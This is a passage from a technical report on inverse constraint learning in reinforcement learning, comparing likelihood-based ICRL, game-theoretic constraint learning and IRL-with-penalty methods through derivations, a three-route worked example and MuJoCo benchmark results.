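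The tie is unsurprising given the three-route example. At convergence the discriminator is 1/2 on both B and C, so GAIL-Constraint subtracts the same 0.69 from each, and the known reward still ranks them correctly. Adding $\log D$ to the reward is in one respect closer to the theory than ICRL's own policy step. Maximising $r+\log\zeta$ plus entropy gives exactly the distribution assumed in the likelihood, $\exp(r)\,\zeta/Z$, whereas ICRL's step, which uses a budget and a multiplier, gives it only when $\zeta$ is 0 or 1.

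The binary classifier failed even though it used the same cross-entropy loss that worked well for GAIL-Constraint. The two baselines differ in how the classifier's output reaches the policy, which suggests that the loss did not cause the failure. Peng and Billard checked this by rerunning the original half-cheetah code and measuring how well each learned constraint overlapped with the true one, which the 2021 paper did not report. They found that the binary classifier and ICRL had learned equally accurate constraints.

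The multiplier caused the gap in reward. Where expert and learner overlap, the binary classifier outputs about 0.5, so a learner that behaves exactly like the expert still incurs a cost of about 0.5 at every step. With a budget of zero, this learner always exceeds the limit, and the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty far outweighs the reward. ICRL's loss leaves almost no cost on shared states, and its multiplier levelled off. When Peng and Billard counted a state as forbidden only if the classifier's output was below 0.2, the binary classifier's multiplier levelled off too, and its reward eventually reached ICRL's.

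The 2021 results still show that alternating between a constraint network and a constrained learner can recover an expert's restrictions from a handful of recordings, but they don't show that the likelihood gradient finds better constraints than ordinary classification. Judging by the rerun, the gradient's advantage on the training task was that its output suited a zero budget without further adjustment. The rule on both robots was also very simple, a threshold on one coordinate, so the tests provide little evidence about constraints with complicated shapes.

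Anwar and colleagues name two limits of their method. The maximum-entropy formula holds exactly only when the environment is deterministic. Where chance plays a part, a gust of wind may push a careful driver somewhere forbidden, and the model cannot separate what the driver chose from what happened by chance. The method also covers only hard constraints. It gives every violation a probability of zero, so it cannot represent a driver who exceeds a speed limit on one trip in ten, within some tolerated average. Later methods address both limits. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), for example, infers constraints that the expert satisfies on average. ICRL also needs a simulator in which the learner can try out what the expert avoids. For an industrial plant that nobody can simulate well, Anwar and colleagues suggest learning constraints from logged data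 alone, which they left to future work.

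## Second view: constraint learning is imitation with inequalities

ICRL's likelihood depends on a model of how the expert chooses among permitted routes. Kim and colleagues don't need that model because they compare the learner with the expert only through expected totals, $J(\pi,f)$ and $J(\pi_E,f)$. They describe constraint learning as a game between two algorithms, a policy player that chooses how the learner behaves and a constraint player that chooses a cost. They build this game from two simpler ones, one for imitation and one for reinforcement learning under a known constraint.

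### Three games

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat imitation as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A reward player picks a function $f$, with values between −1 and 1, from some class $\mathcal F$. The policy player picks the learner's policy:

$$\min_\pi\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f).$$

The reward player's best choice is the function $f$ that gives the expert the largest lead over the learner. In the three-route example, the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and the expert, who may not use A, takes B on 73.1% of trips and C on 26.9%. If the learner drives like the unconstrained driver, the best $f$ is −1 on A and +1 on B and C, which gives the expert a lead of 1.33. If the learner then gives up A but takes B on every trip, a different $f$, +1 on C and −1 on B, restores a lead of 0.54.

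Swamy and colleagues assume that $\mathcal F$ contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. If $f$ rewards trips on B, the expert scores higher than a learner who takes B too rarely under $f$, and higher than one who takes B too often under $-f$. The expert's largest lead is therefore zero only if $J(\pi,f)=J(\pi_E,f)$ for every $f$ in the class. The policy player can always reach zero by copying the expert, so zero is the value of the game. A learner that comes within $\epsilon$ per step of this value earns at most $2\epsilon T$ less than the expert over $T$ steps, for any true reward that $\mathcal F$ covers. For methods that compare actions only in the states the expert recorded, the bound is weaker and grows with $T^2$, because one mistake can take the learner into states missing from the recordings. Swamy and colleagues count GAIL among the algorithms that solve this game or a closely related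 one, with the discriminator as the reward player.

Constrained reinforcement learning with a Lagrange multiplier is also a game, in which one player controls the policy and the other controls only the multiplier $\lambda$. The reward and the cost are both known.

In constraint learning the reward is known and the cost is not. Kim and colleagues look for the policy with the highest reward that is at least as safe as the expert under every cost in a class $\mathcal F_c$:

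$$\min_\pi\;J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{c\in\mathcal F_c}\;J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\le0.$$

Attaching a multiplier to the constraint and moving the minimisation inside turns this into

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F_c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_\pi\;J(\pi_E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c).$$

The learner's opponent now chooses a cost function, as the reward player did, and also sets its multiplier, but it does not control the reward $r$. The cost and the multiplier appear only as a product. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* reports that, for a broad class of costs, the problem is equivalent to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

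### No worse than the expert

Imitation requires the learner to match the expert on every total measured by a function in the class, while constraint learning requires only that the learner incur no more cost than the expert. Kim and colleagues identify this change from equality to inequality constraints as the difference from Swamy's game.

Suppose an expert driver exceeds the speed limit on one trip in ten. A perfect imitator also speeds on one trip in ten, because a discriminator could detect a lower rate. A learner in the constraint game may speed on up to one trip in ten, depending on what earns the most reward within the other limits. It can also differ from the expert in anything that no cost in the class measures, such as its choice between two lawful routes.

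For a fixed learner, the ICRL network of Anwar and colleagues is updated with the gradient of $J(\pi_E,\log\zeta)-J(\pi,\log\zeta)$, which is the constraint player's payoff when the cost is $-\log\zeta$. This cost is zero where $\zeta=1$ and grows without limit as $\zeta$ approaches 0. The two views therefore lead to the same network update from a given batch of trajectories. Their justifications differ, and the game comes with a guarantee about the policy that the likelihood does not provide.

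### The algorithm and its guarantee

Kim and colleagues' algorithm for one task starts from any cost $c_1$ in the class and repeats two steps. In the policy step, it runs constrained reinforcement learning on the known reward with the current cost $c_i$. The budget is $J(\pi_E,c_i)$, the expert's own total under that cost, so it changes whenever the cost does. In the constraint step, it picks the cost that best separates the learners so far from the expert:

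$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal F_c}\;\frac1T\sum_{j\le i}\big(J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big)-R(c).$$

The regulariser $R$ keeps the cost from changing abruptly between rounds. The sum includes every earlier learner, so evidence from the first learner's violations still counts after later learners have stopped committing them. This guards against the forgetting of constraints that Peng and Billard observed in ICRL. After $N$ rounds the algorithm returns whichever of the $N$ costs does best on validation data.

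This update belongs to a family known as no-regret algorithms. Regret is the difference between what the constraint player earned and what it would have earned by playing the single best cost, chosen in hindsight, in every round. For payoffs like this one, the average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Write $\bar\epsilon$ for that average, measured per time step, and $c^*$ for the true cost. If $c^*$ is in the class, then at least one of the $N$ costs leads to a policy $\pi$ with

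$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\bar\epsilon\,T\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r).$$

The policy earns at least as much reward as the expert, and its true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that becomes arbitrarily small with enough rounds. With trajectories of 1,000 steps and an average regret of 0.01 per step, the excess is at most 10 units of cost.

The reward half follows from the choice of budget. The budget equals the expert's own cost, so the expert's policy is always in the set that the policy step searches. The best policy in that set therefore earns at least as much reward as the expert's.

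For the safety half, look at the constraint player's payoffs. Every learner stays within budget, so $J(\pi_i,c_i)-J(\pi_E,c_i)$ is never positive, and the constraint player's average payoff is at most zero. By the definition of regret, no fixed cost would have averaged more than $\bar\epsilon T$ above that, and $c^*$ is one of the fixed costs available. The learners' true cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most $\bar\epsilon T$ on average over the rounds, and at least one learner does no worse than the average. (The last line of the published proof has this difference the wrong way round, but the argument is sound.)

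The proof assumes that the policy step finds the best policy exactly and that the expert's averages are known without error. It does not require the expert to be optimal. The guarantee covers only the policy, and the learned cost may differ from $c^*$. Two costs that differ only in places the expert never visits fit the recordings equally well. Kim and colleagues call recovering the cost exactly a "red herring" on realistic problems.

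Other researchers still want to recover the constraint itself. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) write that the weaknesses of ICRL include a scarcity of recovery guarantees and the amount of trial and error needed to train its policy. Instead of using a policy player, their method learns a model of the environment from recordings of the expert and uses it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. It treats those trajectories as probable violations because the expert did not take them. It also uses the equations that hold at a constrained optimum, under which a constraint can influence a demonstration only where the demonstration touches the constraint's boundary. In simulation, the method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. However,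 it relies on the demonstrations being locally optimal, and the game does not require this assumption.

A learner that copied the expert exactly would satisfy both halves of Kim and colleagues' theorem, with equal reward and no excess cost, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer constraint learning to imitation on the training task. Any advantage would have to come from the slack in the inequalities, which might let the learner do strictly better than the expert.

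### An apprentice that can beat the expert

The idea of a one-sided comparison goes back to 2007, to Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, and that a designer knows which features are good. All the weights $w_i$ are then non-negative, and scaling makes them sum to 1. The apprentice picks a policy and an adversary picks the weights:

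$$v^*=\max_\pi\min_w\;\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,\big(J(\pi,\phi_i)-J(\pi_E,\phi_i)\big).$$

The worst weights put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice does worst relative to the expert, so the apprentice maximises its smallest lead over the expert on any feature. The value $v^*$ can't be negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy earns at least as much as the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, $v^*$ is positive, and the apprentice outperforms the expert whatever the true weights are.

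An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng made the apprentice match the expert's features rather than letting it exceed them. Syed and Schapire point out that such an apprentice does neither much worse nor much better than the expert. They compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible without regard for other cars and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice had the same collision rate, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second.

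A second demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and left the road on purpose. The matching algorithm copied the demonstrator's rate of 2.23 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's apprentice drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and had no collisions. It drove the same way with no demonstrations, so its good driving in this case came entirely from the known signs of the features.

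They also explain when this advantage disappears. If a designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the game as the basis for imitation when the reward is unknown. In a worked example about learning to drive from highway footage, the imitator outperforms the expert.

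In constraint learning, a cost is a feature with a known sign, because more of it is never better. The learner also knows the task reward, which Syed and Schapire's apprentice did not, so it presumably has at least as much room to improve on the expert.

### How much freedom the inequalities leave

Whether it has that room depends on which costs the class contains. Kim and colleagues don't work this out, so the derivation below is the report author's own. It relies only on the fact that every expected total is a sum weighted by the occupancy measure.

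Suppose first that $\mathcal F_c$ contains $-c$ whenever it contains $c$. The learner must then satisfy both $J(\pi,c)\le J(\pi_E,c)$ and $J(\pi,-c)\le J(\pi_E,-c)$, so the two totals must be equal, as with Syed and Schapire's negated features. Kim and colleagues' formal set-up allows such a class, since their costs range from −1 to 1 and the class of all such functions meets their conditions. If the costs in the class distinguish the three routes, the learner must take B on 73.1% of trips and C on 26.9%, for a return of 1.731. It cannot take B every time, even though B is allowed and worth more than C.

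Requiring costs to be non-negative looks like the obvious remedy, but it isn't enough. Let the class contain every cost between 0 and 1, and keep the budget at the expert's own cost. For any state-action pair, one of these costs is 1 at that pair and 0 everywhere else, and its inequality says

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)\le\rho_E(s,a).$$

This holds at every pair. But both occupancy measures add up to the same total, the length of an episode, so the learner can't fall below the expert anywhere without exceeding it somewhere else. The two measures are equal, and the method is pure imitation. The known reward has no influence on the result, because only one policy is left to choose from. (The argument fails if a learner can end an episode early. It could then meet every inequality by stopping at once, and only the known reward would keep it going.)

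Suppose we run the algorithm on the three routes, with costs that start at 0 and can rise to 1, and let $R$ be half the sum of the squared costs. The first learner takes A. The constraint player then sets a cost of 1 on A and 0 on B and C, which is the correct constraint. For the next three rounds, the learner takes B on every trip and earns 2. The four learners have now taken B three times, compared with 2.92 times for an expert over four trips, so the constraint player adds a cost of 0.076 to B. This raises the expert's own cost, and therefore the budget, to 0.055. The best the learner can now do is take B on 73.1% of trips and C on the rest. Its return falls to 1.731 and stays there.

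The correct constraint appeared in the second round, and further training made it worse. The algorithm's final step picks the cost that does best on validation data, so it could still return the earlier one, depending on what the validation measures. If it measures how closely the learner resembles the expert, the final step would pick the later cost.

Kim and colleagues' practical version has the same tendency. Its constraint network gives outputs between 0 and 1 and trains by least squares, with a target of 1 on the learner's data and −1 on the expert's. Minimising that loss at a single pair gives

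$$c(s,a)=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)}\Big)=\max\big(0,\;1-2D^*(s,a)\big),$$

where $D^*$ is GAIL's best discriminator. Ideally trained, the constraint network is a GAIL discriminator turned upside down, with everything above 1/2 cut off. It charges the learner for going anywhere more often than the expert does and pays it nothing for going less often. Cutting off the upper half doesn't prevent imitation, because a learner that does one thing too rarely must be doing something else too often.

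In the experiments, Kim and colleagues also add a buffer to the budget and shrink it to zero during training, because the expert's cost under an untrained network can be so low that the policy can't learn anything. While the buffer lasts, the learner can depart somewhat from the expert's proportions.

A smaller cost class gives the learner lasting freedom. Suppose every cost in the class treats B and C alike, perhaps because the network's only input is whether a road is private. With a cost of $x$ on B and C and $y$ on A, the inequality becomes $(y-x)\,\rho_\pi(A)\le0$. If the class contains any cost with $y$ above $x$, the learner must avoid A but may divide its trips between B and C in any proportion. It takes B every time and earns 2, even though the budget is still the expert's cost. In general, the learner is constrained only on the totals that the class can measure, so a class described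 by a few features leaves the learner free in every other respect.

Kim and colleagues used such a class in tests on a simulated ant, where the cost was a linear function of velocity or position. After ten rounds under the position limit, the learner's reward was 72 higher than the expert's, and its true cost was lower. Under the velocity limit, its reward was 47 higher, but its true cost was also 22 higher. The experts were trained by constrained reinforcement learning on the true cost and were probably close to optimal, so the learner had little room to improve on them.

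Another option is to set the budget to zero and allow only non-negative costs that are zero wherever the expert goes. The expert uses both B and C, so only A can have a cost. The learner again takes B every time and earns 2. The inequalities now restrict only where the learner may go, not how often, so the expert's proportions no longer matter. This version can't represent soft constraints, such as that of a driver who speeds on one trip in ten, because if the recordings contain any speeding, the cost of speeding must be zero.

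The costs have to be non-negative for this to work. Suppose they could be negative, and any cost whose total for the expert is at most zero were allowed. A cost of −0.269 on B and 0.731 on C would then qualify, because the expert's average is exactly zero. The same cost with the signs reversed would also qualify. Together with the ban on A, these two costs would force the learner back to choosing B 73.1% of the time and C 26.9%.

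*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) adapts Kim and colleagues' game to combine a zero budget with a restricted class. The constraint player picks a formula in temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, such as waiting until a light turns green. The cost is 1 if a trajectory breaks the formula and 0 otherwise. A genetic algorithm searches for formulas broken by as many of the earlier learners' trajectories as possible, and it gives a score of zero to any formula that even one demonstration breaks. A penalty on length keeps the search away from rules that merely describe the demonstrations.

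A threshold on the network's output works in a similar way. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the same targets of 1 and −1, but treats a state as unsafe only if the output reaches a threshold, set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task. By the formula above, and with samples of equal size, a threshold of 0.6 means that a state counts as unsafe only if the learner visits it at least four times as often as the expert. If the learner takes B on every trip and the expert on 73.1% of trips, the output is only 0.16, so the learner may continue. But if the expert took B on one trip in five, the output would be 0.67, and B would count as unsafe even though the expert sometimes takes it.

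Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) analyse an extreme version of this rule in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They train the classifier once, against an unconstrained learner with an entropy bonus. The classifier's best output is $\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$. They count a state as forbidden only if this output is infinite, which happens where the expert never goes. On the three routes, the output is infinite on A and equal on B and C, as in the earlier comparison with the unconstrained driver.

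Qadri and colleagues prove that, if the expert visits every state it safely can, the forbidden set is all the states from which a violation is unavoidable. For a driver in a forest, this includes the trees and also the positions and speeds from which the car can no longer avoid one. The condition is demanding because one driver with one destination leaves most safe states unvisited, and the method then forbids those too.

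### Several tasks, one constraint

With a zero budget, the learner need not visit states in the same proportions as the expert, but it is still limited to states the expert visited, unless the cost class is too coarse to enforce this. Maximizing Scobee and Sastry's likelihood also tended to forbid everything the expert did not do. Kim and colleagues expect the same in the game whenever an entropy bonus gives the learner some probability of reaching every state.

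Their remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates when it makes a sandwich, and the same rule applies when it clears the table. The tasks have different known rewards $r^1,\dots,r^K$ and share one unknown cost:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F_c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge0}\;\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[J(\pi_E^k,r^k-\lambda^kc)-J(\pi^k,r^k-\lambda^kc)\Big].$$

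Each task has its own learner and multiplier, since the same cost may need more weight in tasks where violating the constraint earns more reward. The algorithm first discards every cost that any expert would violate and sets the budget to zero for all tasks. It then alternates as before between training the constrained learners and updating the cost on data from all tasks. A zero budget also suits later use on tasks that no expert has demonstrated, because an expert's cost on them is unknown.

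With non-negative costs, each additional expert rules out candidate cost functions. If one driver always takes B, a cost on C fits the recordings. If the data also include a second driver who makes a delivery along C, any cost on C would penalize an expert, so only the cost on A is left.

Kim and colleagues tested this on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. They made the walls permeable and counted each step inside one as a violation, so the constraint to learn was the layout of the maze. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal, in the rightmost column of a 10-by-10 grid, and two starting points. Averaged over three random seeds, the learners matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks after one round.

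The published maps show the effect of the extra tasks. The maze has 36 wall cells and 64 open ones. A network trained on one task found all the walls but also marked 15 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. The network trained on all ten tasks classified all 100 cells correctly. Training ten separate networks on the same recordings, one task each, and combining them afterwards did not help. Averaging their outputs produced 16 false walls, and taking the largest output for each cell produced 33. The benefit therefore came from training a single cost on all the experts' recordings together.

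The ten goals covered the maze well, but a larger environment would need many more. Kim and colleagues show that determining a cost exactly from optimal experts would require as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs, with the constraint limiting each expert. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves per cell would require 400 experts. They argue that an exact cost is unnecessary if learners have no incentive to visit most of the grid.

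Later experiments confirm that the learned constraints depend heavily on how much the demonstrations cover. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tested two kinds of expert on a 6-by-6 grid, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks, with ten demonstrations from each. The method, which also has to learn the experts' preferences, correctly marked the water that both avoided as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary cells that neither had reason to cross. Qadri and colleagues used about 200 start-goal pairs for a simulated car that had to avoid one round obstacle, and they still attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They stopped at 200 because each task requires a full run of reinforcement learning in every round.

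## Third view: constraint learning is inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty

Kim and colleagues' method has three nested loops. The innermost trains a policy, the middle one adjusts the multiplier until that policy meets the budget, and the outermost changes the cost, after which the other two run again. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue that the middle loop is unnecessary. They subtract the learned cost from the known reward and train the policy on the difference with ordinary reinforcement learning. Constraint learning then becomes inverse reinforcement learning in which part of the reward is already known and the network learns a correction to that part.

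The motive is practical. Power grid operators may run the grid safely but not optimally, and nobody has written down every rule they follow. An engineer would like to extract those rules from the operators' records and then train a controller that performs better within them. The method should be easier to tune because it has one fewer loop, and it can use techniques from the much larger literature on inverse reinforcement learning.

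### Folding the multiplier into the cost

Theorem 4.1 of Hugessen and colleagues compares Kim and colleagues' three-player game, in which the learner's reward is $r-\lambda c$, with a game that has no multiplier:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F_c}\;\min_\pi\;J(\pi_E,r-c)-J(\pi,r-c).$$

The two games have the same value if the cost class is closed under scaling, meaning that it contains $\lambda c$ for every $c$ in the class and every $\lambda\ge0$. The constraint player can do at least as well with a multiplier as without one, because it can set $\lambda=1$. It can do no better, because $\lambda c$ is already in the class and the player could have chosen it without a multiplier.

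The three routes have rewards 3, 2 and 1, and only A carries a penalty, of size $w$. The expert earns 1.731 and the learner takes whichever route is worth most after the penalty, so the payoff is $1.731-\max(3-w,\,2)$. It rises from −1.269 with no penalty to −0.269 at $w=1$ and then stays level. Routes A and B tie at $w=1$, so in practice the penalty has to end slightly above 1 to keep the learner off A. A network output of 0.5 with a multiplier of 2 gives the same result as an output of 1 with no multiplier.

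A result from Ho and Ermon helps explain why the multiplier is redundant. When the cost may be any function, the costs in inverse reinforcement learning are Lagrange multipliers, one for each state-action pair, that enforce the requirement that the learner visit that pair exactly as often as the expert. An algorithm that trains both a cost network and a $\lambda$ is therefore scaling one set of multipliers by another. Without $\lambda$, the expert's total cost is still the limit, because the network still raises the cost of pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert.

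The scaling condition rules out the usual design of a constraint network. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* points out that a sigmoid output cannot satisfy the condition because it never exceeds 1. If route A had a reward of 10, a penalty of at most 1 would leave it with at least 9, and the learner would keep taking it. ICRL can use a sigmoid because its multiplier has no upper limit. GAIL-Constraint has no multiplier, but its penalty $-\log D$ can take any non-negative value, so it also avoids the problem. Hugessen and colleagues describe GAIL-Constraint, the 2021 baseline, as a basic version of inverse reinforcement learning for constraints. On this view, it was already an early form of their method, trained with a classifier's loss.

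Requiring the class of costs to be closed under scaling conflicts with Kim and colleagues' guarantee about the policy, which requires the class to be bounded. A class closed under scaling is bounded only if it contains nothing but the zero cost. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such guarantees often fail anyway when a deep network represents the cost and training is only approximate. That is a fair description of practice, but it means the evidence for the simpler method is mostly experimental.

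### From a penalty to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

The second half of the theorem connects the simplified game to the imitation game of Swamy and colleagues. It assumes that rewards and costs both belong to the class $\mathcal F$ of all weighted sums, with real weights, of $d$ fixed features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$. The features take values between 0 and 1 and need not be known. Under these assumptions, any solution of the inverse reinforcement learning problem with rewards of the form $r-c$ also solves the constraint problem.

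Write $\psi_\pi$ for the list of expected feature totals $J(\pi,\phi_1),\dots,J(\pi,\phi_d)$. The expected total of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the totals, so the payoff becomes

$$J(\pi_E,r-c)-J(\pi,r-c)=(w_r-w_c)\cdot(\psi_{\pi_E}-\psi_\pi),$$

where $w_r$ and $w_c$ are the weights of the reward and the cost. This expression is linear in what the learner controls and linear in what the constraint player controls. For payoffs of this kind, Sion's minimax theorem says that the order of play doesn't matter, provided that both players choose from convex sets and that one of the sets is also closed and bounded. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.) Hence

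$$\min_\pi\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\;J(\pi_E,r-c)-J(\pi,r-c)\;=\;\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\min_\pi\;J(\pi_E,r-c)-J(\pi,r-c).$$

The left side is inverse reinforcement learning, and the right side is the constraint game without a multiplier. Since $\mathcal F$ is closed under scaling, we can restore the multiplier without changing the value, which completes the proof.

All the formulas here use $r-c$ as the learner's reward and subtract the learner's total from the expert's. Hugessen and colleagues use $c-r$ instead, with the expert first in their definition of the inverse problem and the learner first in their proof. The difference doesn't affect this theorem, but only because $\mathcal F$ contains the negative of each of its members.

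One step of the published proof needs repair. It treats the set of possible feature totals as a product of ranges, as if the learner could choose each total separately. In the example of the three routes, with one feature per route, each route's share can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the product of those ranges includes taking no route and taking all three at once. The conclusion still holds by another argument. Ho and Ermon use the fact that linear equations and non-negativity define the valid occupancy measures, so these measures form a convex set. Feature totals are weighted sums of occupancies, so they also form a convex set.

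### Where the sign of the cost enters

Hugessen and colleagues want the learned function to be positive, so that it can only penalize the learner. They don't discuss how this restriction fits with the two halves of their theorem, and the analysis below is the report author's own.

Removing the multiplier requires only that the cost class contain every non-negative multiple of its members. The class of non-negative costs meets this condition, so the middle loop can be removed while the network's output still acts only as a penalty. The equivalence with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning requires a much stronger assumption, that the class contains all weighted sums of its members. Such a class contains $-c$ whenever it contains $c$, so a "cost" in it can also reward the learner for visiting certain states.

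Such a class forces the learner to match the expert on every total, as it did in Kim and colleagues' game. The known reward is itself one of the weighted sums, so the learner must also earn exactly what the expert earns. The reward then drops out of the problem, because as $c$ runs through $\mathcal F$, $r-c$ runs through the same class whatever $r$ is. A designer who specified the wrong reward would therefore get a learner with the same feature totals.

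Two features, the reward itself and whether the route is A, are enough to show this on the three routes. The learner has to earn 1.731 and avoid A, and only the expert's mixture of B and C does both. The theorem therefore proves the full equivalence in a setting without the "only forbid" restriction, where constraint learning becomes imitation again.

Ho and Ermon trace the difference between two older imitation methods to the same choice, whether the weights can be negative. Abbeel and Ng's method allows negative weights and produces an apprentice that matches the expert, while Syed and Schapire's requires non-negative weights and can produce one that outperforms the expert.

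The same proof works for prohibitions if we change its assumptions. Keep $r$ fixed and let the costs be sums of the features with non-negative weights. These costs form a convex set, so Sion's theorem applies, and they are closed under scaling, so the multiplier is still redundant. The resulting policy solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,\phi_i)\le J(\pi_E,\phi_i)\ \text{for every } i.$$

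With "is the route A?" as the only feature, the learner takes B every time and earns 2. So Hugessen and colleagues are right that the constrained inner loop is unnecessary, with or without the sign restriction. But the restriction may still make a difference, and replacing the constraint network with an unrestricted GAIL or AIRL discriminator may not produce the same learner.

Even with non-negative costs, the constraint player can choose $c=r$ if the reward is never negative and the class of cost functions contains it. Penalties of 3, 2 and 1 then make every route worth zero, so all behaviour is optimal, including the expert's. This is the same degenerate solution as the all-zero reward in inverse reinforcement learning. To exclude it, training has to keep the cost near zero where the expert goes.

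### IRL-Base and IRL-Plus

Hugessen and colleagues built their method on an existing maximum-entropy algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning. The policy learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience and reuses it. After every 5,000 simulator steps, one gradient step lowers the cost network's output on the expert's data and raises it on the learner's, so a full run of 5 million steps includes 1,000 cost updates. The learner recomputes the costs of stored steps with the current network each time it reuses them, so old experience doesn't carry outdated penalties.

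The simplest version, IRL-Base, clips the network's output to between 0 and 20 and rescales rewards by their running mean and variance. Clipping makes the cost non-negative but breaks the scaling condition. Hugessen and colleagues expect the rescaling to keep the necessary penalties within the range, and they worry more about vanishing gradients. If the network's raw output for a state falls below zero, the clipped cost and its gradient are both zero. When the learner later starts breaking a rule in that state, its violations there produce no gradient to raise the cost.

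Their alternative uses a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, so that its derivative is never zero. It comes with an L2 penalty, a charge on the squared cost along the expert's trajectories. The network then minimises

$$J(\pi_E,c)-J(\pi,c)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\big[c(s,a)^2\big],$$

with $\alpha=0.1$. (The published formula has the first two terms with the opposite sign, but the paper's algorithm has them this way round.) The squared charge applies only where the expert goes, since a safe expert should incur no cost. Elsewhere the cost can grow freely. The regulariser of Anwar and colleagues, by comparison, also pulls towards "allowed" on the learner's trajectories.

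A leaky ReLU can output any number, however negative, if its input is negative enough. It makes rewards slower to learn than penalties but doesn't prevent them. The report author's own calculation shows what this implies. At a single state-action pair that the expert visits, the loss is smallest at

$$c(s,a)=\frac{1}{2\alpha}\left(\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}-1\right),$$

which is negative wherever the learner goes less often than the expert. The table gives the end point on the three routes for a network that can tell them apart, leaving out the entropy bonus and the rescaling of rewards. The learner avoids A in every row.

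| Cost network | Cost on B and C | Trips on B | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped to [0, 20], no L2 penalty | 1 more on B than on C | 73.1% | 1.731 |
| Leaky ReLU with L2 penalty | 0.269 and −0.731 | 77.0% | 1.770 |
| Strictly non-negative, with L2 penalty | 1 and 0 | 87.7% | 1.877 |
| Cost possible on A only | 0 and 0 | 100% | 2.000 |

Without the L2 penalty, the learner has to reproduce the expert's proportions. The penalty lets it deviate enough for the known reward to have some influence, and forbidding negative costs increases that influence. The leaky version ends up giving the learner a reward of 0.731 for taking C, which a true constraint network could not do.

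IRL-Plus combines the L2 version with two changes to the learner. The first is to use two separate critics, which are networks that predict the future total from a given state and action. Because $r-c$ is a difference, one critic can predict the reward and the other the cost. The task reward stays fixed during training while the cost keeps changing, so only the cost critic has to keep relearning. Many Lagrangian methods already have separate critics, and Hugessen and colleagues suspected that these, rather than the multiplier, might explain some of ICRL's earlier success.

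Networks tend to become less able to learn as training goes on, and the other change addresses this. A learner that receives the true reward from the start but the correct cost only later may settle into unconstrained behavior. IRL-Plus therefore resets the last layer of the cost critic at intervals, but does not reset the reward critic. Versions with separate critics also train without the cost critic for their first 500,000 steps.

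### The benchmark comparison

Hugessen and colleagues took their tasks, expert recordings and baseline code from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The five tasks simulate an ant, a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In most of them, the hidden rule forbids part of the horizontal axis. The two baselines were GAIL-Constraint and the maximum-entropy form of ICRL, which the benchmark calls MECL.

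They trained their own methods for 5 million steps with five random seeds and scored the last 50 test episodes on two measures. Feasible reward is the total reward up to the first constraint violation, divided by the expert's return. Violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation. For each measure, they pooled the five tasks and computed the mean, the median, the mean of the middle half of the scores, and the average shortfall from a target score, each with a 95% confidence interval.

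| Comparison | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| IRL-Base against ICRL | generally higher, not always significantly | lower, significantly on three of four statistics |
| IRL-Base against GAIL-Constraint | no significant difference | generally lower |
| IRL-Plus against ICRL | higher, significantly on all four | lower, significantly on three of four |
| IRL-Plus against GAIL-Constraint | higher, significantly on nearly all, the median excepted | lower, significantly on nearly all, the median excepted |

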